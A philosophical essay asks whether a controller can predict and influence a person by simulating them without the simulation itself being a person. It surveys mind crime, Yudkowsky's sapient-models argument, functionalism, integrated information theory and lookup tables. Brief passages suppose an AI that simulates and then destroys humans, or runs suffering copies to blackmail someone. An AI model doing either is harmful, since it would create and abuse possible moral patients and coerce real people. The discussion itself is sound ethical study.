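# Influencing a person by simulating them, without the simulation being a person

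## The question and where it comes from

People who want to influence someone usually start with some idea of how that person will react. A salesman guesses, a political campaign reads its polls, and a shop may fit a statistical model to a customer's past purchases. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have asked what happens when that idea becomes a working computer model of the person's mind. A model that detailed might have thoughts and feelings of its own, and then whoever runs it is experimenting on somebody. The question is whether anyone can use such a model without creating a new person.

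Suppose a fundraiser holds a scan of a woman's brain, detailed enough for a computer to run. He starts the scan, shows the running brain a letter asking for money, notes how much it decides to give, and resets it. He does this with ten thousand different letters. Then he posts the woman the letter that worked best, and she sends a cheque.

She has a complaint against him, since he used something very private to get around her judgement. Whether he wronged anyone else depends on whether the simulation runs contained a person. If none did, she is the only victim, and he did unusually intrusive market research. But if each run contained a person, ten thousand others woke up with her memories, read a letter, made a decision and stopped existing, all without their consent.

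In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative theses about minds that run on computers, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, and that speeding up a run does not reduce the experience in it. If each of the fundraiser's ten thousand runs covers ten minutes of the simulated woman's life, then on this view they contain about 69 days of experience in total, even if his machine finishes in an afternoon. That experience would be divided equally among ten thousand separate beings.

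### Terms

The woman is the target, the person someone wants to influence. The fundraiser is the controller, who models the target in order to influence her; an institution or a machine could also be the controller. A model is anything the controller uses to predict the target, such as a table of average donations by women of her age. A simulation is a model that predicts by running through the target's states step by step. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, uses the word more widely, for any system designed and created to model another process, including set-ups that place a living subject in a virtual environment. An emulation, or mind upload, is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's thinking and behaviour. The fundraiser has an emulation. Most models used to influence people today are not simulations in the narrower sense.

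Bostrom and Shulman adopt a definition on which an entity has moral status if and only if it or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for the entity's own sake. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters in this way, and many people would say that a mouse is one. A moral person is a moral patient with the standing people usually give to a human being, including claims against being used or killed. A person-level simulation is a simulation that is itself a moral person. A simulation that is not a moral person could still be able to suffer, so showing that it is not a person does not settle whether the controller may do as he likes with it.

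People who first hear the fundraiser's case often ask whether the thing in the computer is *her*. Whether it is a person is a separate question, and the answer may be different. Bostrom and Shulman propose that a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious, and they propose separately that an emulation can count as the survival of the person it copies, much as someone survives a coma. A philosopher could accept the first claim and reject the second. Only personhood matters to the charge against the fundraiser. If the scanner had garbled some of the woman's memories, so that the simulation took itself to be someone with another name and another childhood, he would have used and deleted a person who was not the target. This would be no better than using and deleting a duplicate of her.

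### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about how to build AI that is safe for humans, gave an early and influential statement of the worry in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He worried that an AI that models the people around it might create further people inside itself. He wrote, "Not necessarily the same person, but people nonetheless."

He begins with astronomy. The first models of the planets used cycles and epicycles and looked little like the solar system. Later astronomers used the laws of gravity to infer that Neptune existed, because Uranus strayed slightly from its expected path. To do this, they had to model a simplified Uranus and the other known planets from moment to moment. Their predictions were so good because the model resembled the real system point by point.

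A machine that searches for accurate predictions of humans, rather than planets, will favour whichever models best fit what humans do and say. Humans report pains and argue about the mystery of consciousness, so the most accurate model has to predict these remarks too. One way to do so is to reproduce the processes that lead people to make them. If a model of this kind, built to predict Yudkowsky, is asked who it is and whether it is conscious, it will answer that it is Eliezer Yudkowsky and seems to have subjective experiences, for much the same reasons that he would. Yudkowsky draws here on his earlier essay against "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly as people do, for the same physical causes, but experience nothing. Anyone who finds zombies absurd will find it hard to explain why Yudkowsky's report of having experiences is true but the model's is false.

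The remaining issue is that the simulations are discarded. A machine that reasons about people will consider many hypotheses about them and drop the ones that the evidence refutes. If the hypotheses are themselves people, they "die when they are disproven", and Yudkowsky imagines this happening to millions, billions or trillions of them. The fundraiser is even more casual about it. He needs each simulation only until he has read off the size of the gift, and he deletes the successful ones along with the failures.

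One reply Yudkowsky considers is that the model will be abstract wherever there is uncertainty, and that the abstractions will keep it from being conscious even while it gives good odds on what the person will say. He answers that this would be convenient but nobody knows it to be true, because an element marked "abstract" is still part of the computation and interacts with the other elements, and the whole may be sentient. That is a fair answer to someone confident that no person is present. But it gives no positive reason to think that a model with large parts abstracted away is a person, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does. He calls the whole outcome likely "though not certain", and only for a mind that is powerful enough, has no aversion to creating sentient beings inside itself, and tries to model a human as accurately as possible.

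Another reply is that a machine clever enough to build such a model will be clever enough to avoid building it. Yudkowsky responds that a mind simpler than a human's might be sentient, so a fairly immature system could create one by accident. The reply is even weaker when the controller is a human with a commercial motive, who may knowingly build the model anyway.

### Sapient models and mind crime

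Yudkowsky and others later developed the argument in *Mindcrime*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, under the name "the problem of sapient models". The problem arises if the best predictive models of humans are detailed enough to be people. The entry also covers other ways a machine might come to contain people, for instance by modelling possible future versions of itself, but these have little to do with influencing anyone.

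The later account is more careful than the original in noting that an efficient predictor may never consider one specific human at all. When it doesn't know some fact about the target, it can work directly with a probability distribution over the possible values, which usually takes less computation than running a separate simulation for each. So a machine able to model people in detail might not need the fundraiser's brute-force method. The Arbital entry treats this as somewhat reassuring but not a guarantee, since a model of a range of possible humans may still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. It also says that with unlimited computing power, the best models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many versions of them. Nobody knows how close to that limit a real machine has to come before its models of people become conscious.

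Besides being deleted, a simulation might also suffer. A shorter introduction on Arbital uses the example of a man called Fred. If Fred is unhappy, or might be, a machine predicting him will try out thousands or millions of hypotheses about an unhappy Fred, and these hypotheses may suffer while they run. The same concern applies to influence, because some of the fundraiser's ten thousand letters presumably work by fear, guilt or grief. With an emulation, he can only find out whether a letter frightens the woman by frightening the simulation.

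The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls moral harm to beings that exist only inside a computation "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12* (Grace 2014), a reading guide to the book in which he introduced the term, summarises his main example, in which an AI simulates humans to learn about human psychology, then quickly destroys them. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports that a writer named Rourke applies the term to any abuse or exploitation of digital minds, which would cover a company that overworks an AI employee. Bostrom's narrower sense fits the present question better, because the simulated people in his example are a by-product of trying to learn about people in general.

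Saad estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. By "large-scale" he means tens of thousands of simulated minds or more, interacting with one another. If such simulations do become feasible, he thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that people will run many of them without believing that there is anyone inside. These are one philosopher's personal estimates, and he gives no calculation behind them. The 40 per cent estimate still matters because it describes a controller who has misjudged what he is running, rather than one who is cruel or indifferent.

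Honest doubt does not entirely excuse him either. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, compares the situation to two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and then hear what may be a knock from inside. One cannot tell whether it was the wind, and the other concludes they may as well start fumigating. The essay calls this reckless and recommends at least the easy, cheap precautions.

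### Three claims in conflict

The problem can take the form of three claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. Effective influence needs an accurate model of the target.
2. A sufficiently accurate model of the target is a moral person.
3. A controller can influence a target effectively without creating a moral person.

These claims cannot all be true if "accurate" means the same thing throughout. A controller would need a model of a certain accuracy to influence someone effectively, and any model that accurate would be a person, so no controller could influence someone effectively without creating a person.

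Whether the two claims conflict therefore depends on how much accuracy each requires. Here *a* is the least accuracy a model needs to be of real use in influencing the target, and *p* is the accuracy at which a model is necessarily a moral person. If *a* is smaller than *p*, a controller can keep the model's accuracy between them and influence the target effectively without creating a person. The conflict is then only apparent, because "accurate" means less in the claim about influence than in the claim about persons. If *a* is equal to or larger than *p*, any model accurate enough to be useful is also a moral person, and that person is harmed whenever the influence succeeds.

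Yudkowsky's argument does not settle which of these holds, because it concerns a machine that builds the *most* accurate model it can, which a controller seldom needs. The fundraiser wants to know which letter will bring in the most money and does not need to predict the woman's dreams. Arbital makes a similar point about aeroplanes. A very rough model may include only approximate shape, mass and engine power, whereas a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the airflow over the wings. Someone who only wants to know roughly when the plane will land can leave out the airflow. However, *a* varies with the controller's goal. It may be low for getting a woman to open an envelope and much higher for getting her to leave her husband.

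The value of *p* is harder to determine, because philosophers disagree about what makes anything a person. Someone who thinks that no computer could ever be conscious may say that *p* does not exist, and that the fundraiser can run his ten thousand trials without wronging the simulations. Bostrom and Shulman hold that minds can run on silicon as well as on neurons. On their view, a faithful emulation is at least conscious, so the fundraiser's trials are morally problematic.

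Treating accuracy as a single scale is also a simplification, because two models could predict the same behaviour equally well and work quite differently inside. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom declines to assume that a program has a mind merely because it behaves like a human in all situations. If he is right to be careful, some very accurate models might be persons and others not. A controller who needed high accuracy could then avoid creating anyone by choosing the right kind of model. To tell the kinds apart, the controller would want what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that clears a program only if it is certainly not a person.

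### Influence by prediction and influence through the simulation

So far the simulation has been a source of information, used for influence by prediction. The fundraiser learns from it which letter to send, and the letter influences the woman, who need never find out that the simulation existed.

Instead of sending a clever letter, the fundraiser could write to the woman that he has a copy of her running on his computer, and that it will suffer until she pays. This is influence through the simulation, because she is moved by the fact, or only the claim, that the simulation exists. The literature on mind crime has included it from the start. According to Grace, Bostrom's reasons for simulating beings that matter morally include not only learning about psychology but also blackmail and making outsiders unsure whether they are themselves simulated. Saad likewise distinguishes simulations that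 make a threat credible from those that a machine runs to predict human behaviour.

The simulation has to meet different requirements for the two methods. For prediction, it must respond to the letters as the woman would. The fundraiser gains nothing more if it is also a person, and a lifeless model that forecast equally well would serve him just as well. For blackmail, the forecasts hardly matter. A copy too crude to predict any of her decisions might work, as long as she believes it can suffer and cares whether it does. The threat would fail if she knew the simulation was lifeless, so a blackmailer whose victim asks for proof has a motive to create one that is a person. If she doesn't ask for proof, he may not need a simulation at all, in which case he wrongs only her.

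## What would make a simulation a person

A full emulation of the fundraiser's target would have her memories, her plans and her picture of herself, because it could not reproduce her thinking without them. If it were also conscious, it would be hard to name anything a person needs that it lacked. The dispute over full emulations is therefore mostly about consciousness, and it is far from settled. Chalmers (2014) observes in *Mind Uploading* that there is nothing close to an orthodox theory of which systems can be conscious, and that nobody has a "consciousness meter" to point at a machine.

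The main accounts differ on whether a full emulation would be a person. They also differ on whether a different program could make the same predictions without being a person, which is a more practical question for a controller.

### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system's states cause one another and its behaviour, not on what the system is made of. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, thinks this is close to the truth about consciousness. He points out that nobody knows how a silicon system or a mass of neurons could be conscious, and he sees no principled difference between the two that would rule out consciousness only in silicon.

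He supports this with a thought experiment. Imagine a computer containing one element for each neuron in the woman's brain, where each element gives exactly the outputs that the neuron would give for the same inputs. The computer does the same for any other parts of the brain that matter. Chalmers calls this a functional isomorph of the brain. Now suppose that surgeons turn her brain into such a system gradually, replacing one neuron at a time. The argument then goes as follows:

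1. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so the woman behaves as she would have without the surgery. If she said beforehand that she was conscious, she goes on saying so.
2. Her consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade over many replacements, or remain to the end.
3. It does not disappear suddenly, because then a single neuron, or some tiny part of one, would make the difference between rich experience and none.
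4. It does not fade, because then at some stage she would be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience. She might see in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset.
5. So it remains to the end, and the finished system is conscious without a neuron in it.

The fourth step is the weakest. The replacements guarantee that the woman will describe a colourful sunset whether or not she sees one, so her description is no evidence that she does. People can also be this wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, insist that they can see. A defender of Chalmers can answer that brain damage has disturbed these patients' judgement, whereas the woman reasons as well as ever. But this answer assumes that people who reason well can't be so wrong about their experience, and someone who thinks that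 experience depends on neurons has no reason to accept that.

Chalmers accepts that gradual replacement might turn everyone into zombies, but only as a logical possibility. He adds that few people would take this seriously once their own friends had been through the surgery and were behaving normally. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they could all be mistaken. Still, his argument shows that anyone who disagrees with him must accept that a clear-headed woman could be wholly deluded about what she is feeling.

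If Chalmers is right, the fundraiser's emulation of the woman is conscious. He also thinks a conscious upload of someone still alive would presumably have some rights, though not the original's rights to possessions and friends. So the simulated woman could well have a claim against the fundraiser.

According to the argument, two systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. It doesn't cover a program that predicts the woman's behaviour using a different organisation, so it gives no reason to think such a program is conscious and doesn't prove that it isn't. Functionalists can therefore accept that an accurate predictor need not be a person, but they still have to say which predictors are not persons.

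*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a different route, a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it couldn't. The diary model matches her only on the sort of thing the diary covers, though that may still be enough for someone who only wants to know how she reacts to letters.

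### How fine the organisation has to be

The phrase "the same causal organisation" is unclear until we specify what is organised. In the woman's brain, molecules affect other molecules, neurons affect other neurons, and larger circuits interact. Her thoughts also affect each other, as when a worry about money makes her suspicious of a stranger's letter. Functionalists can disagree about which of these patterns a system must share with her to have her experiences.

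The gradual-replacement argument is most convincing when the parts replaced are small. Suppose the surgeons replaced her whole visual cortex at once with a device that gave the same outputs by a different internal method. If her visual experience then vanished, nobody could object that a tiny change had made all the difference. If they replaced her entire brain at once with any device that behaved the same way, there would be no intermediate stages to argue about. So the argument gives good support to copying a brain neuron by neuron, but much less to coarser copies, which a controller would prefer.

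How much the controller must leave out to avoid creating a person depends on which interactions make the woman conscious. If the interactions between individual neurons matter, he could model her as a few hundred brain regions, or as a list of beliefs and moods, without reproducing what makes her conscious. If the interactions between larger circuits matter, he could not rely on leaving out the neurons, since a model of the circuits might be conscious too. If the interactions between thoughts matter, a program with no simulated neurons could be a person, provided that its fears, beliefs and intentions affected one another as hers do. This last possibility is the worst for the controller, because he wants to use her fears, beliefs and intentions to predict her.

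Researchers who want to emulate brains face a similar problem about behaviour. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe it as a search for "scale separation". A system has scale separation if someone can predict its large-scale behaviour without following every smaller-scale detail. A computer has it, because its logic operations can be modelled without the details of its electric currents, but a turbulent fluid does not. They list eleven levels of detail, from broad computational modules (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most participants thought that emulating a brain would require something between level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds electrical currents and the concentrations of various chemicals.

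This was a small poll about an engineering problem, and the workshop avoided questions about the nature of mind. Even if those levels are right for behaviour, consciousness might depend on finer or coarser ones. One participant, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, also objected to the report on engineering grounds. In an interview with the AI research institute MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said it dealt almost entirely with gathering data on the brain's structure and did not explain how to work out what an unknown system does with its inputs. He thinks nobody can settle the right level of detail without knowing how to do this.

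### Biological views

Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. The best known is the philosopher John Searle, who attributes consciousness to the brain's "biological causal powers", according to the summary in Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). On this view, a simulated brain does not feel anything, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm, but he points out that a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is more like computing than like wetness.

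If the biological theorists are right, no computer program is a person, and the fundraiser may do as he likes with his emulation. But this permission doesn't extend to every kind of model. If he grew a working brain from her cells and tested the letters on that, biological theorists would have no general reason to think it wasn't a person.

Defenders of these views have difficulty saying which biological property matters, and why. Neurons have a membrane, a metabolism and a particular chemistry, and an artificial neuron might share some of these and lack others. Without a reason to pick one, it is unclear which property the surgeons' replacements would have to lack for the woman's experience to disappear.

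The physicist Roger Penrose also thinks computers cannot be conscious. He suspects that structures inside neurons exploit unknown quantum-gravitational effects, and that brains can therefore do things that no computer can calculate. A computer could still predict the woman perfectly if Searle is right, even though it would feel nothing. But if Penrose is right, no computer could calculate some of her behaviour, so the controller's digital emulation would not be conscious and would also fail to predict her fully.

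### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure. The theory begins with features of experience, such as its unity, and infers what a physical system must be like to have them. Its central quantity, Φ ("phi"), measures roughly how much more the whole system determines about its past and future states than its parts do separately. If cutting the system in two would lose none of this, its Φ is zero. Densely interconnected tissue, such as much of the cerebral cortex, should have a high Φ.

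Integrated information theory assigns Φ, its measure of consciousness, to the physical machine rather than the program. The simulated neurons in an emulation excite one another in dense loops, but each physical transistor in an ordinary computer affects only a few others at a time, in much the same way whether the computer is emulating a brain or processing a payroll. Defenders of the theory conclude that an ordinary computer would have little or no consciousness, however faithful its emulation. Under the theory, a machine whose physical parts acted on one another as neurons do could be conscious while running the same emulation.

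This theory contradicts the idea that a model becomes a person once it is accurate enough. Two machines could make identical predictions about the woman even if only one of them contained a person. A controller who accepted the theory would need to be careful about which computer to use, but could run any program on it.

Integrated information theory also conflicts with the argument from gradual replacement. Chalmers allows for two versions of the surgery. In one, a silicon circuit replaces each neuron, and in the other, a distant computer does the processing and communicates with the brain by radio. If the theory is right, the woman might stay conscious in the first version and gradually lose consciousness in the second, even though she would behave identically in both. Critics add that Φ can be high for simple, regular grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent. Defenders accept that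 such grids would be conscious. Anyone who can't believe this has reason to doubt the reassuring result about ordinary computers too, since it comes from the same measure.

### Whether a copy exists

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests an approach to moral standing that avoids the question of consciousness. He opposes irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly when their owner does it, and thinks the destruction is worse the harder they are to replace. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one, so deleting it is at worst like damaging property.

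Aaronson connects this to a conjecture that human choices sometimes depend on unknown quantum states, which cannot be copied. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics implies that no procedure can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A copying machine would have to turn a state with amplitudes α and β into one with amplitudes such as α² and αβ, but quantum states can only change in ways that are linear in α and β. If the conjecture is true, nobody could copy a living brain exactly or predict it fully. Every human being would then be irreplaceable, unlike a digital emulation, which can be backed up. Aaronson regards the physical conjecture as an open empirical question and says he is sceptical of the overall picture.

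On this proposal, the fundraiser's ten thousand deletions are not murders, as long as he keeps the original scan. Each deletion destroys only a few minutes of new memories. Wiping the scan after the campaign would be the serious act, unless the living woman counts as a back-up of herself.

Aaronson thinks the question of whether emulations have experiences may be unanswerable, and he counts it as an advantage that he need not decide it. This is a serious gap for the present problem, because if a letter terrifies the simulated woman, restoring her from a file does not undo the terror. At best, Aaronson has explained what is wrong with deleting an emulation, but the controller also needs to know whether he may frighten it.

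Aaronson also doubts that a different program would help. He asks what could entitle anyone to call one entity the real woman and another a mere predictor if both respond to every situation exactly as she would. This is a good question about a *perfect* predictor, but a controller seldom needs one. The question also considers only behaviour, so functionalists can answer that the two entities may differ internally.

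### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap sets out nine success criteria for brain emulation. They consider the last three poorly understood and do not examine them in detail, and they leave open whether an emulation that met the first six would necessarily meet the rest. The right-hand column below shows the point at which a simulation would count as a person under each account of personhood.

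| Level | What it achieves | Where a line might fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's parts at some scale | None |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain | Copyability: destroying the only scan may already be a grave loss |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined | Copyability: the same |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic brain activity, such as a waking or sleeping state | Functionalism: possibly a moral patient |
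| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full human range of behaviour and learning | Functionalism: probably a person, but nobody in particular |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity typical of one brain, with most of its memories and skills | Functionalism: probably a person much like the target |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, and at the limit to fool people who know the target | None: this concerns behaviour |
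| 6b. Mind emulation | The same kinds of experience as the original | Biological views: no computer gets here; integrated information theory: only suitable hardware does |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Survival of the original person | None: someone can be a person without being the target |

A level 4 emulation need not resemble the target at all, so a controller might think of it as a generic test subject and overlook that, on a functionalist view, it could be a person. Level 6a is the most useful for influence, since an emulation that fools the woman's family would also predict her reaction to a letter. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, reaching level 6a does not seem to depend on any strong assumption about the nature of mind. Level 6b does, because it assumes that different physical systems can have the same mental states. A controller could therefore get all the predictions he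 wanted while philosophers still disagreed about whether the emulation was a person.

In practice, an emulation might not fit neatly into any of these levels. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe many compromises between accuracy and the resources required. A modeller can divide each neuron into thousands of compartments or only a few, and the errors grow gradually as the number falls. The program also advances in small time steps. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, but too long a step can make the simulated neurons fire together when real ones would not. If the software that traces the scan misses some synapses (the junctions between neurons), the emulation may lose memories. Linssen and Koene want standard tests to compare an emulation with the original person, but no agreed set exists, and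 they think even a comprehensive one could not establish fidelity by itself.

A cheap, inaccurate emulation may still be a person. One with missing memories, for example, may be a person with amnesia. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity versions could predispose their subjects to mental disorders, including some not found in nature. The fundraiser might save money with such an emulation, but it might predict the woman badly and suffer more than a better one would have.

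For now he could not buy one. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but the largest comparable map in humans covers about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still describes simulating a nematode, a worm with 302 neurons, as an open problem. A company called Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company had not released the part that connects them. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, built from general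 databases rather than copied from one particular mouse. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model to be trained on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). This imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the twin will not be an emulation in the sense used here. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose writer also co-wrote the 2025 report, describes it as plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not in the next few years.

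### Feeling pain and being a person

A model that falls well short of a full emulation might be conscious without being a person. Linssen and Koene find no agreement about which capacity gives a being moral status. The candidates they list include consciousness, reasoning, a concept of oneself, self-motivated activity, and an understanding of oneself as someone whose experiences continue over time. On most views, being able to feel pain is enough to make something a moral patient. The more demanding capacities are better candidates for what makes a moral patient a person.

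Suppose the fundraiser keeps the emulation's circuits for fear and guilt, because they affect how well a letter works, but removes the woman's life story, her plans and her ability to think about herself. If functionalists are right, what remains may still feel fear, without any idea of whose fear it is or what will happen next. He may have avoided creating a person, but he is frightening something like an animal ten thousand times, and most people would object if he did that to mice.

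He also cannot easily be sure that he has removed enough. People with severe amnesia are still persons, and most people give a newborn baby full moral standing even though it has no plans. Deleting the woman's memories therefore might not stop her emulation from being a person. Running the emulation for only ten minutes would not help either, because the whole time it could still expect to wake up tomorrow.

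The table below gives each account's answers for a model running on a computer. Even where the answer is that no person is present, most of these accounts leave open whether a lesser model could suffer. Only the biological views rule out suffering in every program.

| Account | Would a full emulation be a person? | Could a different program predict as well without being one? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, if neurons matter | Yes | Probably, if it does not reproduce how the neurons interact |
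| Functionalism, if thoughts matter | Yes | Only if it can predict without reproducing how the thoughts interact |
| Biological views | No | Yes, since no program is a person |
| Integrated information theory | Not on an ordinary computer, but possibly on brain-like hardware | Yes on an ordinary computer; elsewhere the hardware decides |
| Copyability | It has protection against deletion if it is the last copy | Not if it predicts perfectly; otherwise unclear |

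## Hard cases between a model and a person

The fundraiser could predict the woman using many things that fall between a table of average donations and a full emulation. Philosophers and forum writers have imagined a number of them, mostly to test ideas about consciousness. Each reproduces some of a mind's behaviour in an unusual way. The first has almost nothing in common with a working brain. Later ones are more similar to one, and the last two concern people who exist, if they exist at all, inside some other thinker or machine.

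### A table of every reply

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. Two systems could respond alike to anything said to them even though only one of them was thinking. His example of a system that talks sensibly without thinking is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time someone types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. Block allows that intelligent processing could be unlike ours. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently.

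Suppose the fundraiser wants a table like this for the woman, covering every exchange of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The table needs (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish would not help much. If only ten words made sense at each point, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* ("Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" vs. "Giant Lookup Table", 2008) gives 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ for twenty remarks of ten words each in Basic English, which has 850 words.

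Within its range, the table would predict the woman's replies as well as her emulation does, but it would leave out everything that happens in her between hearing a remark and answering it. Most functionalists would therefore say it has no mind. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary functionalist complains that the table lacks beliefs about its own beliefs, a model of itself and even the ability to write anything to memory. Yudkowsky agrees that there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. One commenter replied that he had no problem with a conscious table, which is what anyone who thinks only behaviour matters should say.

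However, somebody has to fill in the table. Yudkowsky points out that the obvious method is to run a specification of the brain on every possible input. This would create an enormous number of people, some in extreme pain and most of them insane, because most possible inputs make no sense. The harm would be over before anyone used the table. He compares the finished table to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness only because a conscious person is at the other end. If the right table were instead picked out of a huge bin of random ones, he thinks whatever picked it was probably conscious. Only a table that came up by pure chance would have no mind behind it, apart from the philosopher who imagined it, and Yudkowsky thinks that table would not be conscious.

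The fundraiser has ten thousand letters, so his table needs only ten thousand entries, not 10⁴⁰⁰. If he fills it in by running the emulation, any suffering happens during those runs, and reading the table afterwards harms nobody. He could instead use records of how similar donors responded, which would not require running anyone, though his predictions would probably be worse. The table is lifeless either way, so inspecting it would not reveal whether he had harmed anyone in making it.

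### A brain without feedback

A lookup table is too large to build, but a related argument concerns ordinary neural networks. Signals in a feedforward network travel only from input to output, while in a recurrent network, such as the brain, they also loop back. Integrated information theory implies that feedforward networks are never conscious, because their Φ is always zero. Recurrent processing theory implies the same, because it holds that consciousness begins when later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones.

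Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object to both theories. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they interpret using people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, though it may need many more neurons.
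3. No experiment based on such measurements can tell the two networks apart.
4. So a theory that calls one network conscious and the other unconscious is either false or untestable.

The second step rests on a mathematical result that feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Doerig and colleagues give the example of Atari video games, on which researchers reached superhuman scores with a feedforward network and others later did the same with a recurrent one.

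The fundraiser could use this to replace the emulation with a feedforward network that answers every letter as the emulation would. According to integrated information theory, the network would not be conscious. Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could show whether the theory is right about this, though they don't claim that the network would be conscious. If so, a controller who wants to know whether he is hurting anyone couldn't find out by experiment.

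Whether a functionalist would think the replacement was conscious could depend on how he built it. He could make a separate copy of the whole network for each time step and have each copy pass its results to the next. With steps of a millisecond, ten minutes of reading would need 600,000 copies. The simulated neurons in each copy would affect those in the next just as the woman's neurons affect one another a millisecond later. A functionalist who cares about neurons seems to have little reason to think her experience had gone, since the same causes and effects would still be there, spread out in space. But if he trained a new network from scratch to match her answers, it might share none of her organisation, and functionalists would have much less reason to think it was conscious.

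*When philosophical nuance matters* similarly objects that the argument's defenders seem to describe a system's function more coarsely than the theories they attack do. Two networks with the same function under a coarse description can have different functions under a finer one. *Time consciousness* instead traces the dispute to the assumption that a system takes an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one. If experience is continuous, this may be the wrong way to divide it up.

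In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that integrated information theory undermines itself. If the theory is true, consciousness makes no difference to anything measurable, including what people say about their experiences. But the theory's axioms come from such reports. This is a good objection to the theory, but it doesn't show that the feedforward network feels anything.

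### Replayed and encrypted emulations

Running an emulation leaves a series of states that someone could save and play back. A forum post titled *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* asks whether playing them back is wrong, using a man called John Smith:

- **A.** Someone tortures Smith, then restores his body and memory to how they were before.
- **B.** Someone scans his brain and runs a simulation of it being tortured for ten seconds, over and over.
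- **C.** Someone saves every time step of the simulation to disk, then loads the steps into memory one after another.
- **D.** The same as C, but with each step encrypted and the key lost. The key is short, and only one key would give a valid result.
- **E.** The same as D, but with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data itself.

The post's writer is fairly sure that A is wrong and E is harmless, but can't find a clear dividing line between them. In E, the computer writes random digits to memory. With a suitable key, those digits could decode to any brain state, including a happy one. In D, the digits decode only to Smith in pain, although nobody could tell without the key. One commenter noticed that lengthening the key gradually turns C into D and then into E, so there is no obvious boundary between the three.

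Several commenters draw the line between B and C, arguing that the torture happened when the computer first worked out the states and that loading them again adds little or nothing. This seems right if a mind depends on its states causing one another. In the recording, Smith's pain at one moment does not cause his scream at the next, because both come from the disk. A recording also can't respond to anything new. If the fundraiser replays the woman reading one letter and swaps in another, she goes on reacting to the first. He could use a recording to review the moment she became suspicious, but he would need a new run to test each new letter.

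One argument against drawing the line there starts with two computers running the same program in the same way, except that one lacks some code that this run never uses. They do exactly the same things throughout the run, so it would be odd if only one of them produced an experience. But someone could keep deleting unused code until the program could only produce this one sequence of states, much like a recording. Anyone who thinks the original was conscious and the stripped-down program isn't must say at what point in the deletions consciousness disappeared, or accept that unused code matters. I don't know of a fully satisfying answer, though a functionalist can say that what a system *would* do in other circumstances is part of its organisation.

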